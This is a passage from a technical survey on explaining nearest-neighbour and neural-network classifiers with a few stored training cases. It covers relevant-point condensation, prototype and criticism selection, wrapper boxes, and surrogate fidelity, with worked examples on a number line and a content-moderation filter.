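2. For each relevant case r, take all the cases with other labels and turn the space inside out around r, so that a case at distance t moves along the same ray to distance 1/t.
3. Find the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains r and all the moved points. Mark the original case behind each corner as relevant.
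4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every newly marked case until no new ones appear.

On the line, the only link between two classes joins A3 to B7, so the first step finds both relevant cases. In more dimensions, steps 2 and 3 follow the boundary from one wall to the next. For a fixed number of dimensions, the method takes time proportional to n² + nk², where n is the number of training cases and k is the number of relevant ones. *Improved Search of Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (Flores-Velazco, 2022) shows that the search can start from any case, which makes the tree unnecessary and removes the n² term. With 50,000 training cases, n² is larger than nk² only if fewer than about 224 cases are relevant.

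The relevant cases are often, but not always, the smallest set that preserves every decision. Suppose class A has cases at 1, 3, 11 and 13, and class B has cases at 5, 7 and 9. The boundaries are at 4 and 10, and the relevant cases are A3, B5, B9 and A11. But the three cases A1, B7 and A13 give the same boundaries, and none of them is relevant. This is possible because the cases are evenly spaced, so several pairs have the same midpoint.

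Rohrer and Weber prove that, without such coincidences, the relevant cases are the unique smallest exact set. Each wall lies halfway between two cases. If no three cases lie on a line and no four lie on a circle, no other pair has the same halfway plane, so any exact set must contain both cases. Without this condition, finding the smallest exact set is feasible in one dimension but NP-complete in two or more, even with only two classes.

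Measurements with random noise satisfy the condition with probability 1. Counts often don't, because many messages may contain zero insults and so lie on one line. With counts, the relevant cases still preserve every decision, but a shorter list might too.

### How many relevant cases there are

Exactness can require a very large set. Eppstein expects roughly n^((d−1)/d) of n training cases in d dimensions to be relevant when the data and the decision boundary are smooth. A grid shows where this expression comes from. If a million cases form a square grid with 1,000 along each side, a straight boundary parallel to one side passes between two columns of 1,000. If they form a cubic grid with 100 along each side, a flat boundary parallel to one face passes between two layers of 10,000. For a fixed number of cases, the share next to the boundary therefore grows with the number of dimensions.

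| Dimensions | n^((d−1)/d) for 50,000 training cases | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1,357 | 2.7% |
| 10 | about 16,900 | 34% |
| 100 | about 44,900 | 90% |

The estimate omits a constant factor, and Eppstein describes its conditions as deliberately vague, so the trend matters more than the individual numbers. At worst, every training case is relevant and none can be removed, as when the labels of points along a line alternate between A and B. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and unless the data vary in far fewer directions than that, a filter that uses them is unlikely to have an exact set small enough for a person to read.

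An exact set also preserves the classifier's mistakes. With the mislabelled A8 in the data, 1-NN labels everything between 7.5 and 8.25 as A, and the relevant cases are A3, B7, A8 and B8.5. A8 has to stay in the set because it determines the labels in that interval. Keeping it also helps a person checking the filter see where the classifier is wrong.

The share of irrelevant cases can also indicate how well the classifier will do on new inputs. In *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers*, Graepel and Herbrich (2021) compare the remaining cases to the support vectors of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on certain training cases. If r cases are irrelevant, there are 2^r ways to choose which of them to keep, and all give the same classifier. Graepel and Herbrich derive an upper limit on the error rate that falls as r rises. With only about 100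 training cases, the limit is informative if many cases are irrelevant and the analyst expected this in advance.

### Covering each class

A list of border cases doesn't give a good idea of what a class usually looks like. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, wanted a short list that would give a specialist a good sense of the whole data set. They call the cases on this list prototypes, but in the basic method each one is a real training case, and so an exemplar.

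They start from a standard problem called set cover. Draw a ball of radius ε around every case, and find the fewest balls that together contain all the cases. A ball may contain members of other classes, though, which makes its centre a bad representative. Bien and Tibshirani therefore charge for wrong coverings and, because a case deep in another class's territory may not be worth covering, allow cases to stay uncovered for a penalty. The aim is to minimise

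cost = Σ ξᵢ + Σ ηᵢ + λ · (number of exemplars)

Here ξᵢ is 1 if no exemplar of case i's class lies within ε of it, and 0 otherwise. The number of exemplars from other classes within ε of case i is ηᵢ. Each exemplar adds a penalty λ. In the paper, λ is usually 1/n, which is small enough that it only breaks ties between sets that cover the classes equally well.

The cost splits into a separate problem for each class, in which an exemplar costs λ plus the number of other-class cases inside its ball. Set cover is NP-hard, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer an approximate, greedy method. It starts with no exemplars and calculates the gain from each possible addition:

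gain = (own-class cases newly covered) − (other-class cases in the ball) − λ

The program repeatedly adds the exemplar with the largest gain until no addition has a positive gain. The order of selection is also useful, because an operator with room for only five exemplars can show the first five.

For the six cases, with a radius of 1.6 and λ = 1/6, the ball around A2 contains all three A cases and no B case, so adding A2 gives a gain of 3 − 1/6, or 2.83. B8.5 has the same gain in its class. These two exemplars cover every case, so the program stops with an objective value of 0.33. The border pair A3 and B7 would give 2.33, because A1 and B10 would be uncovered. If A8 were in the data, the method would not select it, because its ball contains B7 and B8.5 but no other A case, and adding it would raise the objective value.

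The radius determines how much detail the list shows. With a radius of 1, no ball contains a second case, so the method keeps all six. Bien and Tibshirani use the same radius everywhere, whereas an earlier method by Carey Priebe and colleagues covers a large region belonging to one class with a single large ball. They prefer a fixed radius because a region can belong entirely to one class and still contain variety that the exemplars should show.

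### Handwritten digits and smaller data sets

Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to 7,291 training images of handwritten digits from United States postal codes and tested it on another 2,007. They used a distance that is largely unaffected by how thick or slanted a digit is. The lowest test error was 2.49% (50 mistakes) with 3,372 exemplars, compared with 3.09% (62 mistakes) for 1-NN with every training image. They warn that the 2.49% is somewhat optimistic, because they used the test results to pick the best of many radii.

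The number of exemplars kept for each digit reflects how much that digit varies. The method kept 7 of the 1,005 images of "1", but 493 of the 1,194 images of "0" and 661 of the 731 images of "2". The first exemplar, a "1", covered 986 images of "1" and only four of other digits. People write "1" in much the same way, so a few exemplars are enough.

After the first 458 exemplars, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only itself. Adding these still reduced the test error, so the most accurate set combines a summary with many individually stored images, and even the summary is too long to take in at once.

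On smaller data sets, the lists were sometimes short enough to read. Training and the choice of radius used only two-thirds of each set, and testing used the rest. The table gives the results with straight-line distance.

| Data set | Cases stored by 1-NN | Error of 1-NN (%) | Exemplars selected | Error with exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 512 | 28.9 | 12 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 143 | 38.0 | 34 | 36.6 |
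| Heart | 180 | 21.1 | 6 | 21.1 |
| Liver | 230 | 41.7 | 16 | 41.7 |
| Vowel | 352 | 2.8 | 352 | 2.8 |
| Wine | 119 | 3.4 | 4 | 11.9 |

For the heart data, using six patients as exemplars classified the test cases as accurately as using all 180, and a doctor could look at all six. Four exemplars were too few for the wine data, where mistakes rose from two to seven out of 59. The vowel data did not shrink at all. A class-covering set can be both short and accurate, but only on some problems, and these test sets are too small to establish fine differences.

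### MMD-critic and its criticisms

A reader who sees only typical cases may assume that the whole class looks like them. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical cases are rarely enough to convey complex data. Their method, MMD-critic, selects typical cases and then adds "criticisms", cases that the typical ones represent poorly.

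MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of points differ. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two cases, usually 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones. For n data points x and m exemplars z, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the same whichever exemplars the method picks. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the exemplars resemble many data points, and the last raises it when they resemble each other. Minimising the whole expression therefore favours exemplars that lie where the data are dense without duplicating one another. MMD-critic adds them greedily, one at a time.

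To find criticisms, it compares how similar a case x is to the data and to the exemplars:

w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(xᵢ, x) − (1/m) Σ k(zⱼ, x)

A large positive w(x) means the exemplars under-represent the data around x, and a large negative value means they over-represent it. The method selects as criticisms the cases where w(x) is furthest from zero, using an extra term to discourage near-duplicates.

If class A includes the mislabelled case, its members are at 1, 2, 3 and 8. If similarity halves with each unit of distance, the best single exemplar is A2. The score w is about 0.25 for A8 but only about −0.06 for A1 and −0.05 for A3, so A8 is the criticism. A moderator who saw A2 and A8 under separate headings would learn what the class usually looks like and have a reason to check A8. The method can't determine whether a criticism is a labelling mistake or a real but unusual member of the class.

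A criticism does not have to be a border case. A correctly labelled A at −10 would be an obvious criticism of A2, yet removing it from the reference set would change no decision. Kim and colleagues report a pilot study in which showing typical cases together with criticisms helped people understand the data. They also found that a nearest-neighbour classifier using only the typical cases was competitive with other methods.

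### Weights in ProtoDash

MMD-critic gives all its exemplars equal weight, even if one stands for half the data and another for a handful of cases. ProtoDash, which Gurumoorthy and colleagues (2017), in *ProtoDash*, developed from MMD-critic, attaches a weight of zero or more to each exemplar. The paper's later version, *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives the steps:

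1. For every case not yet selected, calculate its average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the exemplars already selected.
2. Select the case with the largest result.
3. Refit all the weights so that the weighted exemplars match the data as closely as possible, and return to step 1.

The quantity in step 1 is MMD-critic's w(x) with fitted weights instead of equal ones. ProtoDash uses it to estimate quickly which case would help most, while a slower variant, ProtoGreedy, computes the full improvement for every candidate.

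On the same four cases, ProtoDash first selects A2 with a weight of 0.50. The remaining scores are then about 0.19 for A1 and A3 and 0.26 for A8, so it selects A8 next. After refitting, the weights are 0.50 for A2 and 0.26 for A8. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the exemplars with the lowest weights as criticisms, here again A8, so one procedure produces both prototypes and criticisms.

These weights measure how much of the data each exemplar represents. An ordinary 1-NN rule over the selected cases ignores them, so they do not show how much an exemplar affects decisions. An operator who displayed the weights beside a decision would need to explain this difference.

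### Border cases or central cases

Bien and Tibshirani observe that their method keeps cases from regions where one class dominates, whereas condensation methods tend to keep cases on the boundary. They attribute this to the methods' different purposes, since a set that classifies well need not help anyone interpret the data. Three pairs of cases from the line show the advantages and disadvantages of each choice. The last column gives the average distance from the six cases to the exemplar of their class, as a measure of how well the pair represents the data.

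| Exemplars | How a program arrives at them | Boundary | Inputs with a changed label | Average distance to own exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 and B7 | Relevant points | 5 | none | 1.25 |
| A2 and B8.5 | Set cover, radius 1.6 | 5.25 | 5 to 5.25 | 0.83 |
| A3 and B10 | Deleting from left to right | 6.5 | 5 to 6.5 | 1.25 |

The border pair reproduces every decision, while the central pair is closer to the cases it represents. The third pair is a minimum consistent subset, meaning that no smaller subset labels all the training data correctly. But it changes more decisions than the central pair and represents the classes no better than the border pair, so labelling the training data correctly is a weak aim for an explanation.

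Border cases are useful for explaining close decisions. An input at 5.1 is 1.9 from B7 and 2.1 from A3, so the full reference set narrowly labels it B. The border pair shows the two cases that produce this result, whereas the central pair labels the input A. For an input at 2, however, the central pair gives the identical case A2 as the reason, while the border pair gives A3, a less typical member of the class.

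The same conflict arises with handwriting. Bien and Tibshirani's method avoids any "7" that looks too much like a "1", but a set that preserves every decision must keep such an image if it helps determine the boundary between the two digits. The image would probably confuse someone who wants to know what the classifier treats as a "7", but someone asking why the classifier read a particular "7" as a "1" needs that kind of case. A sender whose message was narrowly classified as harmful would likewise learn more from a borderline message than from an extreme one.

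Keeping central cases does not necessarily reduce accuracy. The digit exemplars beat 1-NN with all the training images, while García and colleagues found that none of the methods that keep border cases beat 1-NN with the full training set on their data. The experiments used different data sets, so the results aren't directly comparable, but central cases can plausibly improve a classifier by smoothing a boundary that noisy cases have distorted. Choosing central cases without considering the other classes is risky, however. In a simulation by Bien and Tibshirani, K-medoids, which looks for central cases in each class separately, produced an erratic boundary where the classes overlapped.

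Higher accuracy also means that some decisions have changed. If the operator runs 1-NN on the central cases alone, those cases determine the decisions and can accurately be presented as the explanation. If the filter still uses the full reference set, the central cases only illustrate the classes, and the sender of a borderline message may see cases that would have led to a different verdict if used alone.

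### Moving the points

Selection methods can only choose among existing cases. *Stochastic Neighbor Compression* (Kusner, Tyree and colleagues, 2014) instead takes a small random sample of the training cases, keeps their labels, and moves the points to where they best classify the training data.

Ordinary 1-NN gives the method nothing to follow, because a small movement usually changes no label. Kusner and colleagues therefore replace the single nearest point with a set of probabilities. Training case xᵢ picks reference point zⱼ with probability

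pᵢⱼ = exp(−c · ‖xᵢ − zⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−c · ‖xᵢ − zₖ‖²)

where ‖xᵢ − zⱼ‖ is the distance between them and c controls how strongly the choice favours close points. Adding up pᵢⱼ over the reference points with the correct label gives pᵢ, the probability of labelling xᵢ correctly. The method moves the points to minimise −Σ log pᵢ, which is smallest when every pᵢ is close to 1. It then classifies new inputs with ordinary 1-NN.

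With reference sets 4% of the original size, the method had a lower error than the full training data on four of the seven data sets tested. On census records that indicate whether a household earns more than $50,000, the error fell from about 20% to 15%. The method balanced size and error better than Hart's rule or FCNN on all seven data sets. Random samples of the same size had high error rates, so most of the benefit came from moving the points.

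Exact reduction is still hard when the points need not be real cases. Rohrer and Weber cite a proof by David Heath and Simon Kasif that finding the fewest freely placed points whose cells reproduce a given division of the space is also NP-hard. Such points also lose much of their meaning for a reader. Bien and Tibshirani compared their exemplars, which were real images of handwritten digits, with images that averaged many digits, and found the real images sharper and more varied. They also note that when each case is an English word, a combination of hundreds of words explains little.

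Once a point has moved, it is no longer a training case or an exemplar. The rule still uses it, so the decision claim can be true of it, but no sender wrote the message it describes. An operator could show the nearest real message instead, but that message did not determine the label, and using it as the reference point could have produced a different label.

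## Can a few stored cases make a neural network's decisions?

The pruning and selection methods described so far take the distances between cases as given. For text and images, useful distances usually have to come from a trained neural network. A nearest-neighbour rule applied to the network's embeddings can replace the network's last step, so that the retrieved cases determine the decision. Researchers have found several classifiers of this kind to be about as accurate as the original networks, but most still store the whole training set.

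### Replacing the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifying network turn an input into an embedding. The last layer multiplies the numbers in the embedding by learned weights, adds them up to get a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. A designer can keep the earlier layers and replace the last one:

1. Train the network on labelled cases in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
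2. Run every training case through the network, and store its embedding and label.
3. Run the new input through the same network to get its embedding.
4. Find the k stored embeddings closest to it.
5. Output the majority label of those k cases, and show the cases as the explanation.

A few stored cases can often make a neural network's decisions because training has already moved the classes apart. The last layer can only draw flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to learn embeddings in which flat boundaries can separate the classes, and cases of the same class often end up close together.

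The new rule can still disagree with the layer it replaces. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the last layer labels a message harmful when the first number is larger than the second. A harmful message is stored at (3, 1) and a harmless one at (1.5, 2.2). Both rules label these two messages correctly. The last layer labels a new message at (2, 1.8) harmful, but 1-NN labels it harmless because it is 1.28 from the stored harmful message and only 0.64 from the harmless one.

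Su and colleagues trace the idea to 1999, when Caruana and colleagues proposed using the activity inside a small network as the input to 1-NN or a decision tree. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, extended it to deep networks. Their classifier compares an input's embedding with those of the training cases at every layer. If few neighbours support a label, the classifier gives that label low confidence. Papernot and McDaniel report that this confidence score identified inputs where the model was unreliable, and that looking at the neighbours helped them understand its mistakes. Su and colleagues object that the method needs a lot of storage and computing time.

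### How accurate wrapper boxes are

Su and colleagues call their own version a "wrapper box". It uses only one layer, the one before the output. A language model produces an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word), so they average these to get one embedding per text. They then classify the averages with k-NN or with one of two other simple methods:

- **A decision tree** asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers in the embedding. The answers lead to a group of training cases, called a leaf, and the tree outputs the majority label of that leaf.
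- **L-means** divides the training cases into a few clusters. It finds the cluster whose centre is closest to the input and outputs the majority label of that cluster.

One of their two tasks, ToxiGen, is to recognise harmful statements. It has 9,900 statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, about three-quarters of them benign. The other, e-SNLI, is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It has about 569,000 pairs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for three language models that the researchers had first trained on each task.

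| Task | Classifier | BART-large | DeBERTa-large | Flan-T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Original network | 80.85 | 82.77 | 81.38 |
| ToxiGen | k-NN | 81.59 | 83.73 | 81.38 |
| ToxiGen | Decision tree | 81.17 | 82.55 | 81.28 |
| ToxiGen | L-means | 79.89 | 82.24 | 81.17 |
| e-SNLI | Original network | 90.28 | 91.75 | 90.85 |
| e-SNLI | k-NN | 90.39 | 90.98 | 90.23 |
| e-SNLI | Decision tree | 89.36 | 91.93 | 90.86 |
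| e-SNLI | L-means | 87.46 | 90.91 | 90.73 |

In all six comparisons, k-NN is within one percentage point of the network. The ToxiGen test set has fewer than 1,000 statements, so the gain of 0.74 points with BART amounts to about seven statements. Su and colleagues tested for differences in accuracy and three other measures. They found 6 statistically significant differences out of 48 on ToxiGen, 3 of them in favour of the wrapper box, and 13 out of 48 on e-SNLI. The totals of 48 assume four simple classifiers, but the published results cover three, which makes 36 comparisons per task.

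An operator who compares only accuracy can miss that a content filter is letting more harmful messages through. On ToxiGen with DeBERTa, k-NN was slightly more accurate than the network but caught only 68.3% of harmful statements, compared with the network's 73.9%. The decision tree caught only 62.1%, with almost the same accuracy as the network. Accuracy held up because both classifiers wrongly flagged fewer harmless statements than the network did.

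Su and colleagues also tried four larger language models, the seven- or eight-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, without first training them on the two tasks. The wrapper boxes were much more accurate than the models' own answers, but the comparison is uneven because only the wrapper boxes had labelled training cases for the task.

L-means comes closest to a tiny reference set. Su and colleagues describe it as reducing the training data to two or three examples. However, these examples are cluster centres, which are prototypes rather than exemplars. To explain a decision, the operator has to go back to the training cases in the cluster, which may number in the thousands.

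### Which decisions the cases explain

These cases explain the wrapper box's decisions, not the original network's. If the platform blocks a message based on the k-NN label, the operator can tell the sender that the k neighbours produced the decision. If the platform still acts on the network's label and uses k-NN only to find cases to display, the sender sees the reasons for a different classifier's decision.

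The operator would then be making the imitation claim, which requires measuring fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models agree. Similar accuracy is a poor substitute because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. On ToxiGen, Flan-T5 and its k-NN replacement each classified 81.38% of the test statements correctly. The replacement's fidelity would be 100% if both made the same mistakes, but only 62.76% if their mistakes never coincided, because they would then disagree on 37.24% of the statements.

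Even when k-NN makes the decision, its neighbours explain only the last step. The frozen network still determines which cases count as close, and people may not be able to see why, as *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) also warns. The network was trained on the whole training set, so deleting a case from the reference set doesn't remove its effect on the embeddings.

### Cases consulted and cases shown

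Suppose a k-NN filter uses seven neighbours, and their labels, starting with the closest, are harmful, harmful, harmless, harmless, harmless, harmful and harmless. The vote is four to three, and the filter lets the message through. An operator who has room for only three cases can choose among these designs:

| Cases consulted | Cases shown | Filter's label | Majority among the cases shown |
|---|---|---|---|
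| 7 | All 7 | harmless | harmless, 4 to 3 |
| 7 | The closest 3 | harmless | harmful, 2 to 1 |
| 7 | The 1st, 3rd and 4th closest | harmless | harmless, 2 to 1 |
| 3 | The closest 3 | harmful | harmful, 2 to 1 |

When the closest cases contradict the label, as in the second row, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest cases whose majority agrees with the full vote, as in the third row. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves out the second-closest message only because of its label and makes a narrow vote look more decisive. The operator could reduce the problem by also stating the result of the full vote.

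Consulting only three cases reverses the decision here, but the average loss of accuracy may be small. Su and colleagues found fairly small differences in accuracy over the narrow range of k they tried, although larger values generally did better.

The other two wrapper boxes offer less choice. A decision tree takes a vote among all the training cases in a leaf, and L-means takes one among all those in a cluster. Su and colleagues suggest showing the most central cases that have the predicted label, so the reader sees a few typical cases that support the decision but not the rest of the vote.

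### The effect of the chosen layer

A designer also has to choose which layer's embeddings to use. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) tested every convolutional layer of ResNet18, an image network with 20 such layers by their count. (A convolutional layer detects the same local patterns all over an image.) They trained the network separately on three ten-class data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They then froze the weights and classified the test images with k-NN, using one layer's embeddings at a time. They call this method EBE-DNN.

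It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. With ten neighbours, each gets a weight of one-tenth in the explanation, and every other training case gets zero.

For a photograph of a blue car, the first layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, regardless of what the images showed. The middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, headlights and tyres. The last layers retrieved vehicles more generally, some of which looked quite unlike the photograph. This one example only illustrates the pattern, but it shows that a user could get three very different sets of "similar" cases from the same network.

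The layer also had a large effect on accuracy. On the digit and clothing datasets, embeddings from the middle layers gave the highest accuracy, and k-NN often did better than ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, k-NN matched the network when it used layer 16 or 19, but its accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The number of neighbours mattered much less. Dong and colleagues judged that ten gave the best balance between accuracy and length of explanation on CIFAR-10.

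An operator therefore has to test the layers rather than assume the last one is best. The operator should choose the layer using cases set aside for that purpose, not the test results, which Bien and Tibshirani used to pick their radius.

Dong and colleagues believe that the retrieved cases give some insight into how ResNet18 classifies images, which is more than Su and colleagues claim for a very similar construction. The layer experiments are a reason for caution, because a k-NN rule that uses layer 9 leaves out layers 10 to 20, which ResNet18's own decision depends on. If the k-NN rule is more accurate than the network, it must label some images differently, and for those images its neighbours can't be the reason for the network's label.

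### Building the cases into training

Ordinary training prepares embeddings for the last layer and does not require the nearest stored case to have the right label. Some researchers have therefore put the comparison with cases inside the network, so that training can adjust the embeddings for that comparison. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network that classifies an input by its distances to learned prototypes. They designed the prototypes to lie very close to real training cases, or to coincide with them.

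#### NN-kNN

That network inspired NN-kNN, which compares inputs with the training cases themselves. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, describe an enlarged version for images and text. Each stored case c has a range b, which determines how far away an input can be and still activate the case, and a weight v, which determines how much the case contributes to its class. The network classifies an input q as follows:

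1. Sample some stored cases from every class.
2. Compute the embeddings of q and of the sampled cases.
3. For each case, add up the differences between the two embeddings, number by number, giving more weight to the numbers that training has found important. The result is the distance D(q, c).
4. Compute the activation of the case from b − D(q, c), using an S-shaped function. The activation is close to 1 if q and c are identical and close to 0 if the distance exceeds b.
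5. For each class, add up activation × v over the sampled cases with that label. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

The totals vary smoothly with every learned number, so training can adjust the embeddings, ranges and weights together. The ranges replace k in limiting which stored cases count. An input far from every stored case activates almost none of them, whereas ordinary k-NN always finds k neighbours, however distant.

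Ye and colleagues compared NN-kNN with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 68.9 | 87.5 |
| NN-kNN, embeddings trained with it, 500 cases per input | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| NN-kNN, embeddings trained with it, 2,000 cases per input | 67.5 | 84.1 |
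| k-NN on the network's frozen embeddings | 64.7 | 86.9 |
| NN-kNN on the network's frozen embeddings | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| k-NN without the network | 33.9 | 46.9 |

When its embeddings and cases were trained together, NN-kNN matched the network on CIFAR-10 and scored about four points above plain k-NN on frozen embeddings. On SVHN, joint training gave no gain over plain k-NN. On frozen embeddings, NN-kNN did worse than plain k-NN in both tests. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting (learning details of the training data that don't carry over to new inputs) and to using only 500 cases per input. On two versions of a movie-review task, the jointly trained NN-kNN came within 1.3 points of its comparison network.

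The researchers stopped training each model when its accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so all the figures are likely to be somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that a separate validation set would be sounder, but considered it impractical for their smaller data sets. The convolutional network was weak, with only two convolutional layers, so matching it doesn't show that NN-kNN could match a strong one.

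NN-kNN does make its decisions from stored cases, but a few of them may not be enough to account for a decision. Ye and colleagues print three movie-review sentences with the two most activated cases for each. For "I loved looking at this movie", the model correctly predicted "positive", yet one of the two cases was labelled "very positive" and the other "negative". In another example, the prediction was "neutral" and the two cases were labelled "negative" and "positive". A reader could not work out either prediction from the two cases, because the label came from a total over many more. If the program draws a fresh sample of cases for each input, the same sentence may also get different cases at different times.

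#### Provenance networks

In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) train a network to identify a training case directly. In the simplest version, the network has one output for each training case, and it gives a new input the label of the case whose output is highest. A network trained only to match each case to itself memorises the cases and does badly on new inputs, so Kayyam and colleagues sometimes set a different case from the same class, chosen at random, as the correct answer.

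Without this mixing, the network correctly labelled 84.6% of MNIST test images and 30.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. Mixing half the time raised these figures to 98.8% and 65.1%, but the network then picked out the exact training case for only about half of its training images.

In this version, the named case supplies the label. The network chooses that case using only what training stored in its weights, without comparing the input with the stored image. An operator could therefore delete every training image, keep only the list of labels, and get the same decisions.

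A two-branch version reached 99.1% accuracy on MNIST and 83.2% on CIFAR-10. One branch predicts the class, and the other selects a training case. The selected cases don't make the decisions in this version, because the class branch alone determines the label. In one variant, the network selects only from cases of the class it has already predicted, so the labels always match, and the match is no evidence that the case supports the prediction.

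Kayyam and colleagues also trained this variant on subsets of the data, drawn at random within each class. With 10% of MNIST, or 5,996 images, the class branch still classified 98.3% of the test images correctly. The top case from the other branch belonged to the correct class only 68.3% of the time, so this measurement apparently did not restrict cases to the predicted class. The researchers suggest indexing only representative or borderline cases in future, which a selection method would provide.

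A smaller index would also make the network smaller. In the single-branch version for MNIST, the final layer has 60,000 outputs and accounts for about 123 million of the network's 129 million weights. Kayyam and colleagues report that the case-naming branch becomes less accurate as the training data grow.

### Pruning the stored cases

EBE-DNN shows only ten images to explain each CIFAR-10 decision, but different inputs have different neighbours, so the classifier needs all 50,000 training images. A global explanation of the classifier therefore still contains the whole training set. In Dong and colleagues' example, the ten images retrieved for a photograph of a cat all showed cats, so a classifier that kept only those ten would label every input a cat.

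In *Clustering-based k-Nearest Neighbor Classification for Large-Scale Data with Neural Codes Representation*, Gallego, Calvo-Zaragoza and colleagues use clusters of embeddings to reduce the number of comparisons for each input. This makes the search faster but does not shrink the reference set, because a case skipped for one input may be needed for the next.

A direct test would be to freeze a network, prune its stored embeddings with a method such as Hart's rule or DROP3, and measure how many cases remain and how much accuracy is lost. Santos, Espíndola and Matsubara ran a fairly close experiment in *Estudo de Seleção de Instâncias em Aprendizado de Métrica*. They trained an image network on 90 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 data set, then kept 10% of the training images (4,320 images, or an average of 48 per class). To choose them, a program started from a random selection and tried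 5,000 random swaps, keeping a swap if it improved the accuracy of k-NN on the embeddings. Because 5,000 swaps were too few to try each of the 4,320 places often, a good part of the final set was probably still random.

The researchers then trained the network further on the kept images and ten new classes. Afterwards, 3-NN correctly classified 78.8% of the test images from the old classes, compared with 86.9% for a network trained on all the data. A statistical selection method that favours typical images reached 80.7% with the same number of cases. These losses of six to eight points can't be attributed to pruning alone, because the further training also changed the embeddings. Even 4,320 images would be far too many for a person to examine.

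The results for L-means suggest that much smaller sets might work. On ToxiGen, using a few cluster centres lowered accuracy by at most one point, so the embeddings must already separate the classes in a simple way. Real cases close to those centres might work nearly as well, and the operator could show them to a sender. *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (2020) describes a roughly similar classifier, which selects a few highly representative training cases for each class and gives a new input the label of the closest. Related work continues on large pretrained networks. For example, *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) builds readable rules from prototypes in the frozen embeddings of a network for gastrointestinal images.

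Pruning is also likely to look better on the training data than it really is, because a network has usually learned to separate its own training cases more cleanly than new ones. If nearly all the training cases lie in tidy clusters, a deletion test will indicate that one or two per class are enough, even in places where new inputs from different classes overlap. A designer can guard against this by training the network on one part of the data and pruning a reference set drawn from another. The pruned classifier then needs a final test on cases used in neither step.

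Another useful test would be whether a method selects the same exemplars when the data change slightly. Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2025), in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, ran this test when they compared two new selection methods with seven established ones on 15 real data sets. They repeated the selection on overlapping parts of each training set and calculated how many of the chosen cases were the same. Their data were tables of measurements, not network embeddings. With embeddings, the test would also require retraining the network with a different random seed, since new weights move every stored case and may give it different neighbours.

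## How well do a few cases reproduce another model's decisions?

A k-NN rule on a network's embeddings is a new classifier, so its cases explain a platform's decisions only if the platform uses it to make them. Often that isn't an option, because an outside auditor can't change the platform's filter, and the platform may not want to replace a filter it has already tested. Instead, one can leave the target classifier unchanged and build a surrogate from a few training cases. The surrogate makes none of the platform's decisions, so its cases can support only the claim that it imitates the target classifier.

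### The target's labels

The surrogate has to copy the target's decisions, so each exemplar needs the label that the target gives it, even if the recorded label is different. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) defines its selected cases as training cases paired with the class that the target assigns to them.

Suppose the training cases on the line are A1, A2, A3, B7, B8.5 and B10, plus the case at 8 that was mislabelled A. Despite the mislabelled case, a network trained on all seven classifies everything below 5 as A and everything above 5 as B. An auditor builds a 1-NN surrogate from the cases at 3, 7, 8 and 8.5. If the surrogate uses the recorded labels, it classifies inputs between 7.5 and 8.25 as A, where the network classifies them as B. If it uses the network's labels instead, the case at 8 becomes a B and the two models agree everywhere.

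If the network had instead memorised the mistake, the surrogate should copy it. When an exemplar's network label differs from its moderator label, the operator should show both. Otherwise a sender could mistake the network's label for a moderator's judgement.

With a 1-NN surrogate that carries the target's labels, the formula for fidelity becomes

fidelity = (inputs to which the target gives the same label as to their closest exemplar) / (all inputs compared)

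The true labels do not appear in it, so an auditor can measure fidelity on messages that no moderator has read.

### When one class is common

A surrogate that blocks nothing can still score well when blocks are rare, and less extreme surrogates can hide the same problem. Suppose the network blocks 50 of 1,000 test messages, and an auditor compares three surrogates:

| Surrogate | Agrees on the 50 blocked messages | Agrees on the 950 allowed messages | Fidelity |
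|---|---|---|---|
| Never blocks | 0 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Lenient | 20 | 940 | 96.0% |
| Strict | 45 | 905 | 95.0% |

The lenient surrogate has the highest fidelity, but it reproduces only 40% of the network's blocks. The strict surrogate reproduces 90% of them, though its fidelity is no higher than that of a surrogate that never blocks. Because people mostly ask for an explanation when the filter has blocked them, the auditor should report agreement separately for each of the network's labels. The auditor should also compare overall fidelity with that of a surrogate that always gives the most common label.

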